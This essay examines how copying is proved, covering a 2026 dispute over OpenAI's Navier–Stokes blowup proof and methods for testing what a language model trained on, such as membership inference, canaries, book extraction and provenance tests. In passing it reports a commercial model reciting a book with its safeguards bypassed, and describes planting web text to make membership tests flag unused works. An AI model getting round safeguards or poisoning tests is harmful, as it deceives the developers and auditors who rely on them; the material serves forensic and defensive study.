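Companies that expect to be accused of copying can prepare a defense. In the 1980s Phoenix Technologies wanted to sell a replacement for IBM's BIOS, the built-in program that starts a personal computer and runs its basic operations. It used a method called clean-room development. One group of engineers studied IBM's program and described what it did without including any of its code. A second group, who had never seen IBM's program, wrote a new one from that description. A company that works this way can show that the second group didn't copy the code, provided that the description contained none of it and the company can prove who saw what.

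A clean room can also show how similar two independent works are. The chipmaker NEC had made processors compatible with Intel's, and Intel accused it of copying microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a chip. NEC could not plausibly deny access, because its engineer had studied Intel's microcode. For the lawsuit, NEC hired an outside engineer to write microcode for the same job without seeing Intel's. His version resembled Intel's in many of the same places that NEC's did. In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), the judge found this compelling evidence that the hardware's constraints had caused the similarities. NEC had in effect measured how much similarity arises without copying, which Selle's expert had not done.

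A language model trained on most of the public web can't serve as the untainted engineer for any program that was on the web. It could do so for a secret program, or for a proof still in draft, if its developer can show that the material was never in its training data or its prompts.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 a dispute broke out over that kind of secret. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a blowup. OpenAI published a proof that a blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

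About 12 hours earlier, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced a closely related result. Buckmaster describes their collaboration as purely personal. They had proved a blowup, also with a smooth outside force, for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

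The table puts together the dates given by the two sides. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check a proof.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain the Euler blowup with a smooth force |
| August 22 | They verify it in Lean |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears a rumor that two Millennium problems have fallen, and sets its model to work on the open ones |
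| September 3 | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about rumors of his work |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents reach the Navier–Stokes proof |
| September 6 | OpenAI finishes verifying it, and its staff speak to Buckmaster |
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish, shortly before midnight |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes |

### Access: the drafts and the rumor

The pair's work could have reached OpenAI by two routes. The first was Codex. Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put all their drafts into it throughout the project. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he recounts asking OpenAI whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training.

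Storing drafts on a company's servers creates a real opportunity for copying, and is much better evidence of access than mailing a song to publishers who sent it back. But it doesn't show that any of the drafts reached the model. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* points out that OpenAI trains on some users' interactions, but its business agreements restrict how it can use customers' data. It also notes that outsiders didn't know which kind of account Buckmaster had.

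OpenAI addressed this route in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published with the proof. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it could not "rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it said this was unlikely. De-identified data is user data from which the company has removed anything that shows whose it was.

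The next evening OpenAI went further and told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months to have affected the system, even through training. Smithsonian Magazine reprinted the statement.

The second statement is narrower than the first, so the two do not quite contradict each other. The second covers Buckmaster's prompts since early July, a period that includes the August breakthrough. The first covered both men's use of OpenAI's products, with no limit on dates, and the project had been going for most of a year. Earlier drafts might have shown which approach they were pursuing, although by Buckmaster's account progress was slow until August. For the period that both statements cover, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out an influence to being certain, a day later, that there was none. It could be certain if, say,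 its training data stopped before July, but it didn't explain how it knew in the sentence it gave the newspaper.

The second route was the rumor, and the two sides agree on much of what happened. OpenAI says that the rumor, together with the sudden improvement in its model, inspired the effort, and that it realized only later that the rumor concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we were curious if ours could do it too". So news of the pair's work did influence OpenAI's decision to try. It remains unclear how much the rumor contained. Hearing that a famous problem has been solved helps a rival see where effort may succeed, but hearing that the solution used a smooth force would be far more useful. Buckmaster says that Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had been passed to OpenAI, but that information may not have included the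 method.

Some reports stated the accusation more firmly than Buckmaster did. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* said he alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. In his own statement, Buckmaster said he had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know whether the company had used the pair's data. He wrote, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, denied that his team had prompted its models with the pair's prompts or proofs.

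### Similarity: how alike are the proofs?

Buckmaster first became suspicious when OpenAI's staff told him that their result was "forced", which he wrote was "a bright red flag". He knew of almost nobody else who was trying to produce a blowup with a smooth force, and he did not believe that a model would arrive at that approach within days from the problem statement alone.

The official problem statement does mention a smooth force, however. It lists four alternatives, labeled A to D. Proving A or B would show that the fluid always stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that it can break down under a smooth force. OpenAI says that it gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. If so, some agents were bound to try a smooth force no matter how few mathematicians were doing so, and the habits of mathematicians are a poor guide to how likely the match was.

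But people at OpenAI chose those prompts after hearing the rumor. Buckmaster also says he learned during the calls on September 6 that the team had started with the unforced problem. So it matters when and why OpenAI first gave its agents C and D.

A closer comparison requires some of the mathematics. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explained the strategy behind Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. Terence Tao is a mathematician at UCLA, and Buckmaster had talked him through the main ideas by phone. Write the equation of motion as N(*u*) = *f*, where *u* is the flow and *f* the outside force. Start with a gently varying flow *u*₁ that needs a force *f*₁. Then add a fine ripple, *u*₂. The force must now change by

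N(*u*₁ + *u*₂) − N(*u*₁).

Each step adds a fairly large ripple that requires only a tiny change in the force. Repeating this with finer and finer ripples can make the flow blow up while the force stays smooth.

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026) starts from a single vortex. Fluid spirals in toward an axis and flows out along it, so the core becomes a thinner and thinner column. With time τ left before the blowup, the radius of the core shrinks in proportion to τ^(1/2) and its height to τ^(1/2 − *h*), where *h* is a fixed number below 1/100. The speed around the axis grows without limit, in proportion to τ^(−1/2 − *h*). By itself, this flow would need an infinite force in a ring around the core. The proof adds rapidly oscillating pulses in the ring, on ever finer scales, whose effects cancel the infinite part of the force.

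Both constructions add finer and finer oscillations to a simpler flow so that the force stays smooth. In the flow Tao describes, the added ripples produce the blowup, whereas the vortex in OpenAI's proof is already blowing up and the pulses keep the force under control. An observer can call the proofs similar or different depending on how much detail they consider, and the participants have done both. OpenAI says that the proofs "differ significantly". According to Live Science, Buckmaster disputes Altman's remark that the approaches appear to be different. Scientific American reported Bubeck as saying that OpenAI had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but described its Navier–Stokes method as similar to the pair's.

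OpenAI's Euler proof also reaches a stronger result than Buckmaster and Alpöge's because it needs no outside force, so OpenAI could not simply have copied it from their drafts.

Few people are in a position to judge the details. The mathematician James Maynard said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's 166-page manuscript. Buckmaster apologized for his and Alpöge's Euler paper, which he called "AI slop". The computer checks establish that the proofs are correct, but not whether they were copied.

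### Common source: Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Much of the likeness may have come from the work of two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most researchers were using computer simulations to look for a blowup. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead stacked infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, so that together they formed a singularity. By 2023 they had used this method to make a version of the Euler equations blow up, but the force they needed was rough. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on this work. Buckmaster says the same of his own team, and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

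The Madrid papers were public, so both teams could have started from them without knowing of each other. That would explain why both ended up with layers of oscillation and a force, just as real bees explained the similarity between the two pins in *Rosenthal*.

OpenAI's references complicate the explanation. Its Navier–Stokes paper lists 16 works, including a 2019 paper by Buckmaster but none by Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. By late October, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* (2026) did cite several of their papers, and noted that they too had used one layer of spinning fluid to amplify a smaller one. The missing citations in the Navier–Stokes paper are consistent with three possibilities. OpenAI gave its Euler proof to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, so the Madrid ideas could have reached the second proof through the first. The agents may also have absorbed the ideas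 in training without any record of where they came from. Or the vortex construction may draw less on the two men's work than journalists assumed.

A common source also explains only the features it contains. If both teams had used a peculiar intermediate step that appears in no published paper, the Madrid work could not explain it, and the step would have the same role as the misprint in the textbook. Buckmaster identified no such step, and could not have when he wrote, because he had not seen OpenAI's proof.

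### Independence: the prompts and the agents

OpenAI says that nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler problem for about 50 hours and solved it. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, and shared them among the groups. It says the group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents, which exchanged 2.7 million messages. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started.

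That much work makes independent discovery easier to believe, but it doesn't rule out a head start, since a team that had picked up a useful hint would still need to do most of it. Buckmaster complains that OpenAI first described the process as simpler than it was. He says its staff showed him one prompt and told him the model had simply been given the problem, then corrected this account during the call: a whole team had been involved, they had tried easier problems first, and Codex had written the prompt. In its published account, OpenAI also says that a team chose problems and guided the agents, so the two sides now disagree more about what OpenAI first said than about what happened.

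The effort did not meet clean-room conditions. People who had heard the rumor wrote the prompts. OpenAI was still training the model and switched the agents to a newer version partway through. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet.

Coincidence also deserves some weight. On September 8, Tao (2026) noted that a third group had just released work on the Euler blowup, "by sheer coincidence". Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar had used a neural network to find a promising candidate for an unforced blowup, though without a full proof. Their timing shows that several groups were making progress on these equations at once. Because they used the more conventional approach, it is weaker evidence of how often two groups would independently choose a smooth force. Before OpenAI's announcement, Tao had also written that the pair's method was very likely to extend to Navier–Stokes.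 If so, someone who knew the method, or who worked out a similar one from the Madrid papers, might have finished quickly.

The quarrel over credit is weaker evidence than it looks. Buckmaster says that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author, and that when he threatened to go public he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Even if the conversation went as Buckmaster describes, both people with something to hide and people who expected an unfair accusation might talk that way.

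### Records that would settle the matter

Different records would test the different ways in which the pair's work could have influenced OpenAI's proof.

| Possible influence | Records that would test it |
|---|---|
| The model trained on the drafts | The pair's Codex account settings and session dates, and an inventory of the data used to train the internal model and any model it was built from |
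| OpenAI staff read the drafts | Logs of who opened the Codex sessions |
| The rumor shaped the prompts | The messages in which the rumor reached OpenAI, and every prompt with its date and author |
| The agents picked up the idea during the effort | The agents' messages and the web pages they read |

OpenAI says it offered to let the pair see all of its prompts. The prompts could show whether and when someone steered the agents toward a smooth force, but not what the model had learned in training. The agents' messages have the same limit as the Bee Gees' work tape, because an agent may propose the right idea in its first message, with no record of where the idea came from.

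For the Codex route, the training inventory matters most. If it contains none of the pair's sessions, the model did not learn from them directly. If it contains some, they may still have made no difference. OpenAI could test whether they did with an experiment like NEC's, giving the same prompts to a saved version of the model that had never trained on the drafts. If that version found a similar proof, the drafts were not necessary, although the original model might still have used them. A failure would be harder to interpret, because an older version would probably be weaker at mathematics. The test would also be expensive, since Bubeck put the computing cost of the original effort at several million dollars.

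In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), posted on November 20, Tao reported that Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force, again with heavy use of AI. They had done the same for the Euler equations with Matei Coiculescu. For Navier–Stokes they used a more conventional method: they built an approximate solution by computer, then proved that an exact one lies nearby. These results add to the pair's standing as mathematicians, but they are not evidence about what OpenAI's model had learned by September.

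### Matching discoveries

A dispute over a scientific discovery would require different evidence. Suppose a team of biologists describes an unpublished enzyme to a chatbot while drafting a paper. Months later, the chatbot's developer announces that its agents have found the same enzyme by searching public DNA databases.

The evidence of access would be of the same kind as in the Navier–Stokes dispute, because the biologists put unpublished work into a company's product. The similarity would be weaker evidence than a match between two proofs, because two teams that search the same databases can find the same enzyme independently. Their choice to search the same part of the databases would still need explaining. The developer's staff might have heard about the biologists' work and pointed the agents there. An inventory of the model's training data would not reveal that influence, but the instructions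 that the staff gave the agents could, so those are the records to request.

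## Testing what a model was trained on

Publishers of directories and maps have long planted false entries to catch copiers. One example reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). Rural, a small Kansas telephone company, published a directory of its customers. Feist, which made directories covering wider areas, asked to license Rural's listings. Rural refused, and Feist used them anyway. Feist's 1983 directory contained 1,309 listings identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted.

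The four false listings, like a wrong house number shared by two city directories, were far better evidence of copying than the 1,305 true ones, because the invented customers existed only in Rural's directory. Rural still lost because the Court held that copyright does not protect a plain alphabetical list of names, towns and telephone numbers.

An AI model can reproduce a telltale mark in the same way. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London found that early versions of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, sometimes produced pictures with a distorted version of the watermark that Getty Images puts on its photographs. An artist drawing a football match would have no reason to write Getty's name across it, so the mark is strong evidence that the model trained on Getty's pictures. It is weaker evidence that Stability AI took them from Getty's own site,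 since other sites also display watermarked Getty pictures.

Most works carry no such mark, so to find out whether a model was trained on an ordinary novel, an auditor usually has to look for fainter traces in how the model responds to the text.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a given item was in a model's training data by how the model responds to it. It relies on the tendency of models to find the texts they trained on more predictable than similar texts they did not. The simplest version of the test has three steps:

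1. Feed the text to the model and record the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
2. Take the logarithm of each probability, average them and reverse the sign. The result is called the loss, and a low loss means that the model found the text predictable.
3. Flag the text as training data if its loss is below a chosen threshold.

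Some texts are predictable to any model, so a low loss doesn't by itself show that a model was trained on a text. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed this problem with a model that classifies pictures in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They trained it on half of a collection and used the loss to guess which half each picture came from. The guesses were right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the test should have been most reliable, only 48% had been in the training data. Most of the test's advantage over chance came from pictures with a high loss, which the model had clearly not trained on.

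Carlini and colleagues accounted for how predictable each picture would be even to a model that hadn't trained on it. They trained extra models, some with the picture in their data and some without it, and recorded each model's loss on it. They then calculated a likelihood ratio from how probable the suspect model's loss was in each group. At low false positive rates, this method found about ten times as many training pictures as earlier methods.

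The models trained without the picture show how much similarity to expect without copying, a measure that Selle's expert lacked in the Bee Gees case.

### The comparison that an accuser cannot make

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody outside the developer can make this comparison for a commercial model. The relevant false positive rate is the probability that the test would flag a text if the developer had trained the same model on the same data without that text. To measure it, the accuser would have to train such models and count how often the test flagged the text. But the accuser doesn't know what else was in the data or exactly how the developer trained the model, and retraining would also be expensive.

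Trying the test on other texts does not solve the problem. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain poem would still, by some accident of training, predict its words very well, while no model predicts the comparison poems well. The false positive rate estimated from the comparison poems would be zero, but the true rate for that poem would be one half.

Accusers have nevertheless tried several substitutes for the missing models. One is to compare the suspect text with texts published after the developer stopped collecting data, since the model can't have trained on those. But later texts differ in other ways. A news article from 2023 mentions people and events that are missing from the training data of a model trained in 2022, so the model will predict an article from 2016 better whether or not it trained on it. Researchers have built simple classifiers that didn't use the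 language model. On several published benchmarks, these classifiers distinguished training texts from later ones better than the membership tests did.

Another group of researchers narrowed the gap by comparing scientific papers posted in the month before a model's cut-off date with papers posted in the month after. Simple classifiers could not tell the two sets apart. This approach works only for texts published close to the cut-off. The developer may also have collected its scientific papers a year before the cut-off, in which case neither set would be in the training data, even if the model had trained on thousands of older papers.

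A newspaper could instead compare a published article with unpublished drafts of it. Zhang and colleagues argue that this fails for two reasons. The final version is usually more polished than the drafts, so a model may assign it a higher probability for that reason alone. Publication also changes what other people write. In the paper's example, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list that also includes "Leo Osborne", and a developer trains a model on the web after removing every passage from the books. The model will still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it has trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites that mention him.

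The same problem weakens some evidence in lawsuits. Authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, but a model could have learned to do that from reviews and other people's summaries, which in copyright terms are a common source.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, worked out how a defendant might attack such evidence at trial. The accuser gives the judge a list of pictures that the test has flagged. The defendant then presents new pictures, close lookalikes that everyone agrees were not in the training data, and the test flags many of these too. In their experiments, the false positive rate on lookalikes was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. They concluded that the tests can detect what kind of picture a model memorized, but not reliably which picture.

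### Attempts to rescue the method

Pratyush Maini, one of the researchers who had proposed the comparison with drafts, later helped to show how easily such comparisons go wrong. The researchers' method, dataset inference, pools evidence from many texts to test whether a model predicts the suspect texts better than comparison texts from the same source. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled a single blogger's posts and divided them into three groups. They trained a model on one group, then used another as the suspect texts and the third as the comparison. The model had not trained on either of these two groups, but in all five versions of the experiment the method wrongly indicated that it had trained on the suspect posts. Small differences in topic and vocabulary between the posts caused these false results.

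To fix this, they have another model write the comparison texts in the blogger's style. Artificial text also differs from real text, so they train two classifiers to tell them apart. One gets only the text, while the other also gets the suspect model's response to it. If the second classifier does better, the extra information must have come from the suspect model. They report a high detection rate and few false positives on blog posts and on larger collections such as Wikipedia.

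This deals with differences in style, but probably not with the Harry Potter problem. A model trained on other people's quotations from the blog would also respond differently to the real posts, even if the developer never collected the blog itself.

Other researchers have tried to limit the share of flagged texts that were never in the training data. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, guarantee a limit on the expected share, and *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar goal. This share is closer to what a judge wants to know than the false positive rate is, because when few of the tested texts were in the training data, most flags can be false even if that rate is low. But any such guarantee depends on knowing how the test behaves on texts outside the training data, which is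 the original difficulty.

A dishonest accuser could also manipulate a membership test. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) describes how a disgruntled author could plant text on the web that makes the test flag a work an honest developer never used.

The most informative reply is an experiment that supplied the missing comparison. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2 1B, a small language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and the order in which the model trains on it. They repeated a late stage of training, covering 50 billion tokens, and inserted 7,814 documents of their own. Each came from a pair matched for type, length and difficulty, and they tossed a coin to decide which of the two to insert. The institute's released model had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions,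 so it showed how the model would have behaved had the documents not been added.

Training on a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2.2% on average, compared with the partner document, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But documents varied so much that this small shift was rarely enough to identify any one of them. The table gives the share of documents inserted once that the test caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of documents that were not inserted.

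| Test | Same threshold for all documents | Separate threshold for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the model trained without the documents | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| The same, adjusted for how noisy each document's score is | 8.8% | 31.4% |

If a test catches 3.8% of the documents that were in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of those that weren't, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 3.8. If half of the suspect documents were in the data, 79% of the flags would be correct, but if only 1 in 500 were, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. Separate thresholds helped mainly with short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. With the simpler comparison, the test caught 52% of those posts but only 5.5% of scientific papers.

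So giving the accuser the missing model would remove the obstacle that Zhang and colleagues identified, but the test would still fail for most long documents that appeared once in the training data.

The test works better on collections of documents than on single ones. With 13 matched pairs of documents, it had an 80% chance of detecting the insertions at a false positive rate of 5%. A publisher with thousands of articles is therefore much better placed to use it than a novelist with one book. The test also works better on documents that are repeated in the training data. It detected about 6% of scientific papers that had appeared once, 41% of those that had appeared four times and 79% of those that had appeared eight times, though the figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs at each level of repetition.

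The result for collections depends on having the right comparison texts. Training on so many scientific papers also made papers outside the training data more predictable, by about 4.3% per token. That is more than the 2.3% that a paper gained from being in the data itself. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers from outside the training data with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly flagged the papers in more than 99.9% of trials, and using more papers would not have corrected the error.

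An outsider also needs a good substitute for the model trained without the documents. A model trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well, with the test needing 14 pairs instead of 13. The test needed 87 pairs when the substitute was an earlier version of the suspect model, saved before the final stage of training. Few commercial developers publish enough for an outsider to train a substitute.

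### Canaries

Banaei and colleagues knew which documents to compare because they had done the randomization themselves. A data owner can introduce the same kind of randomness before publishing by planting a canary, a random string whose later appearance in a model's behavior shows that the data was used. A canary serves the same purpose as Rural's fictitious listings, but it also lets the owner calculate the false positive rate.

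The test that Zhang and colleagues recommend works as follows. The owner draws a string *x* at random from a set *X* of possible strings, each equally likely, and publishes *x* with the work, perhaps in a part of the web page that browsers don't display. Once the suspect model is available, the owner measures its loss on every string in *X* and ranks them from lowest to highest. The owner concludes that the model trained on *x* if *x* is among the first *k*, having chosen *k* in advance. Then

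false positive rate ≤ *k* / |*X*|,

where |*X*| is the number of strings in the set.

A model that did not train on *x* may rank the strings in any order, but only *k* of them can occupy the first *k* places. Since *x* was equally likely to be any string in the set, its chance of being among them is at most *k*/|*X*|. This holds for every model the developer might have trained without *x*, so the owner doesn't need to train any of them.

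Suppose a newspaper gives an article a random nine-digit identifier, such as 456-844-200, out of a billion possibilities. If the newspaper makes an accusation only when the true identifier ranks first, the false positive rate is at most one in a billion. The rate is at most one in a million if the newspaper accepts any rank in the first thousand, and at most 1% if it accepts any rank in the first ten million. Testing a billion strings would take a lot of computation, but the newspaper can draw 999 other identifiers at random and rank the true one among them. A model that had not trained on the identifier would put it first at most one time in a thousand.

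The bound assumes that, apart from any training on *x* itself, nothing that went into the model depends on which string the owner drew. An owner who picks a memorable number breaks this assumption, and so does one who looks at the model's rankings and then claims to have planted whichever string came first. Depositing the string with a third party before publication would guard against such a false claim. The string must also have had no effect on other pages in the training data. An identifier that readers use to cite the article would appear on many other pages, and a model could learn it without training on the article. A hidden, meaningless string is safer, but another site may still copy the whole page, including the string. The test would then show that the model trained on some copy, but not that the developer visited the newspaper's site.

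Canaries have practical limits too. They can't help an author whose book came out years ago without one. A developer may strip hidden text from pages before training, and a string that appears only once in the training data may leave too faint a trace to detect. In these cases the bound on false positives still holds, but a negative result is weak evidence that the developer did not use the data. Since repetition strengthens the trace, a newspaper would probably do better to put one string on many pages than a new string on each.

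Zhang and colleagues also accept a related method, which watermarks the text itself. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the owner writes or edits the text to favor words from one of them. A model trained on the text becomes slightly more likely to use those words. The test can detect this even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. Because the key was random, the owner can calculate how often the same bias would appear by chance.

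### Getting a model to recite

An owner who planted nothing can try to make the model reproduce the work. Zhang and colleagues treat this, too, as a test with a false positive rate. Let *P* be the set of prompts the owner tries, and *U* the set of plausible continuations. If each continuation is about equally likely in advance, the chance that a model that never saw the work will reproduce it is at most roughly |*P*|/|*U*|.

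The size of *U* depends on the prompt. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing about what a model was trained on, but a news story can continue in a vast number of ways. If the writer had only two equally good choices at each of the next 50 tokens, there would be 2⁵⁰ possible continuations, or about a million billion. Even if the accuser tried a million prompts, the chance of producing the true continuation by luck would be about one in a billion. This figure is only illustrative, because real sentences are less regular and some phrases are easy to predict. But it explains why a few sentences of exact, unusual wording are much stronger evidence than a low loss. The accuser must also make sure that the prompt didn't supply the text and that the model wasn't looking it up on the web.

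Recent work has extracted most of a book from a model. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, but had not memorized most of the books tested. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) tested commercial models by giving them the opening of a book and repeatedly asking them to continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its safeguards bypassed, reproduced nearly 96% of the same Harry Potter book almost word for word. GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4% before refusing to continue.

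Courts have begun to rely on this kind of evidence. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, and in November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled largely in its favor. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT produce the lyrics, and the court reasoned that they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The evidence therefore met the test for striking similarity that the Seventh Circuit set out in *Selle*. The Munich court also held that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics. A week earlier, the High Court in London had taken a different view of what counts as a copy in law, holding in the Getty case that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures.

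A failure to extract a text proves much less than a successful extraction. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Meta acknowledged that it had trained Llama on the plaintiffs' books, yet even prompts designed to make the model recite them produced no more than 50 words from any one book. An auditor who knew only that result might have concluded that the books were not in the training data.

Extraction can't show which copy of a popular text the model learned from, as with the Gettysburg Address. Even if the model reproduces a whole chapter, it could have learned it from a pirated copy, a licensed one or both.

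### Was this model built from that one?

Sometimes the disputed source is another model. Developers often fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of examples. A company that releases a model under a license may suspect that a competitor has fine-tuned it and is selling the result as its own.

Comparing two models' answers, the obvious test of whether one was derived from the other, can badly mislead when both were trained on similar data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models from Pythia, a family of research models, produced the same next token. A Pythia model agreed 77.1% of the time with a model fine-tuned from it, and 79.8% of the time with a sibling that its developers had trained separately, from scratch, on nearly the same data. A published similarity test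 would have declared the siblings related, with odds of about 1 in 100,000 that the match was chance.

Kuditipudi and colleagues use the order of a model's training data, which differs between separately trained models because developers normally shuffle the data at random. A model memorizes later training data slightly better than earlier data, and a model fine-tuned from it inherits this faint record of the order.

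To run the test, the original developer takes a sample of its training texts and notes the position *t* of each in the training order. It measures how probable the suspect model finds each text, and subtracts the figure for an unrelated reference model, since some texts are predictable to any model. It then calculates the rank correlation

ρ( log *p*(suspect) − log *p*(reference), *t* ).

A positive correlation means that the suspect model predicts the later texts better than the earlier ones, after correcting for ordinary differences in difficulty.

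If the suspect model is independent, every shuffle of the data was equally likely to have been the real one, so any correlation is due to chance. The test therefore gives an exact p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the models are unrelated. As with a canary, the auditor uses known randomness in place of the missing model. The test works however similar the two sets of training data are, because the other developer would have shuffled its data differently.

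The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but the developer can test many texts. With 100,000 texts, a correlation of 0.02 would arise by chance less than once in a billion tests.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on 41 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo models. In their detailed results, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but seven models, although their summary reports only six exceptions. The three OLMo exceptions were still below 10⁻⁴. Three of the four Pythia exceptions had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fine-tuning that hid the connection had also damaged the models. The test also found strong evidence (a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰) that one widely used Pythia model was trained on data with duplicates, although it is documented as trained on the version without them.

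The test's main limitation is that only someone who knows the training order can run it, and many developers won't disclose even what data they used. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that an outsider can check the result. The test can work without access to the suspect model's probabilities, because the developer can estimate them from text the model generates. If the developer has only text that the suspect has already published, one version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another can work with a few hundred, but it takes more computation because it requires retraining copies of the original model on reshuffled data.

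Newer tests need less information but have weaker guarantees. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes. Its name comes from scholars' practice of using shared variants to work out which manuscripts descend from which. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the method selects 40 that the original model consistently gets wrong, preferring those where an unrelated model rarely gives the same wrong answer. The suspect model is then given the same 40 questions. In one example, a model fine-tuned from the original gave the original's wrong answer to 39 of them. An unrelated model from the same company did so on 10, about what guessing among four options would produce.

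Across 770 pairs of models, *Stemma* detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%, a likelihood ratio of about 88. That is good evidence, and much better than the four earlier methods in the comparison provided. However, the false positive rate comes from 672 unrelated pairs of public models, not from a known random draw. If two developers separately trained models on the same flawed set of exam answers, the models might make the same mistakes, and the benchmark may contain few such pairs. The test also assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade it. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn that no one should use a *Stemma* score as the sole basis for an accusation.

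*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding all of the suspect model's ancestors in a list of candidates. The method repeatedly tests whether one candidate is significantly closer to the suspect than the rest, and if so adds it to a set of likely ancestors. In one experiment with 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average.

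The formal guarantee limits how often the set omits a true ancestor, but not how often it includes a model that isn't one. The statistical test checks whether all the remaining candidates are equally close to the suspect, and unrelated models may not be. A separately trained sibling, like the one in the Pythia experiment, could be closer to the suspect than the other candidates are and end up in the set. The method is therefore useful for choosing which models to investigate, but a poor basis for an accusation.

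A developer can also plant evidence in the model itself before releasing it. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) use models in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized components, called experts. They train a few secretly chosen experts to favor words from a secret list. The developer can later examine a suspicious text, work out where those experts would have acted, and check whether the favored words are too common there. Across eight models, the test detected 92.5% of the marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. It still detected about 80% when someone had used the marked model's outputs to train a different kind of model, which matters for disputes over distillation because the competitor never has the weights. As with canaries, a developer can't add the mark to a model that has already been released.

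### Influence without similarity

All these tests look for a resemblance in wording, mistakes or patterns of probability. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, a kind of influence in which the training data does not visibly resemble its effect.

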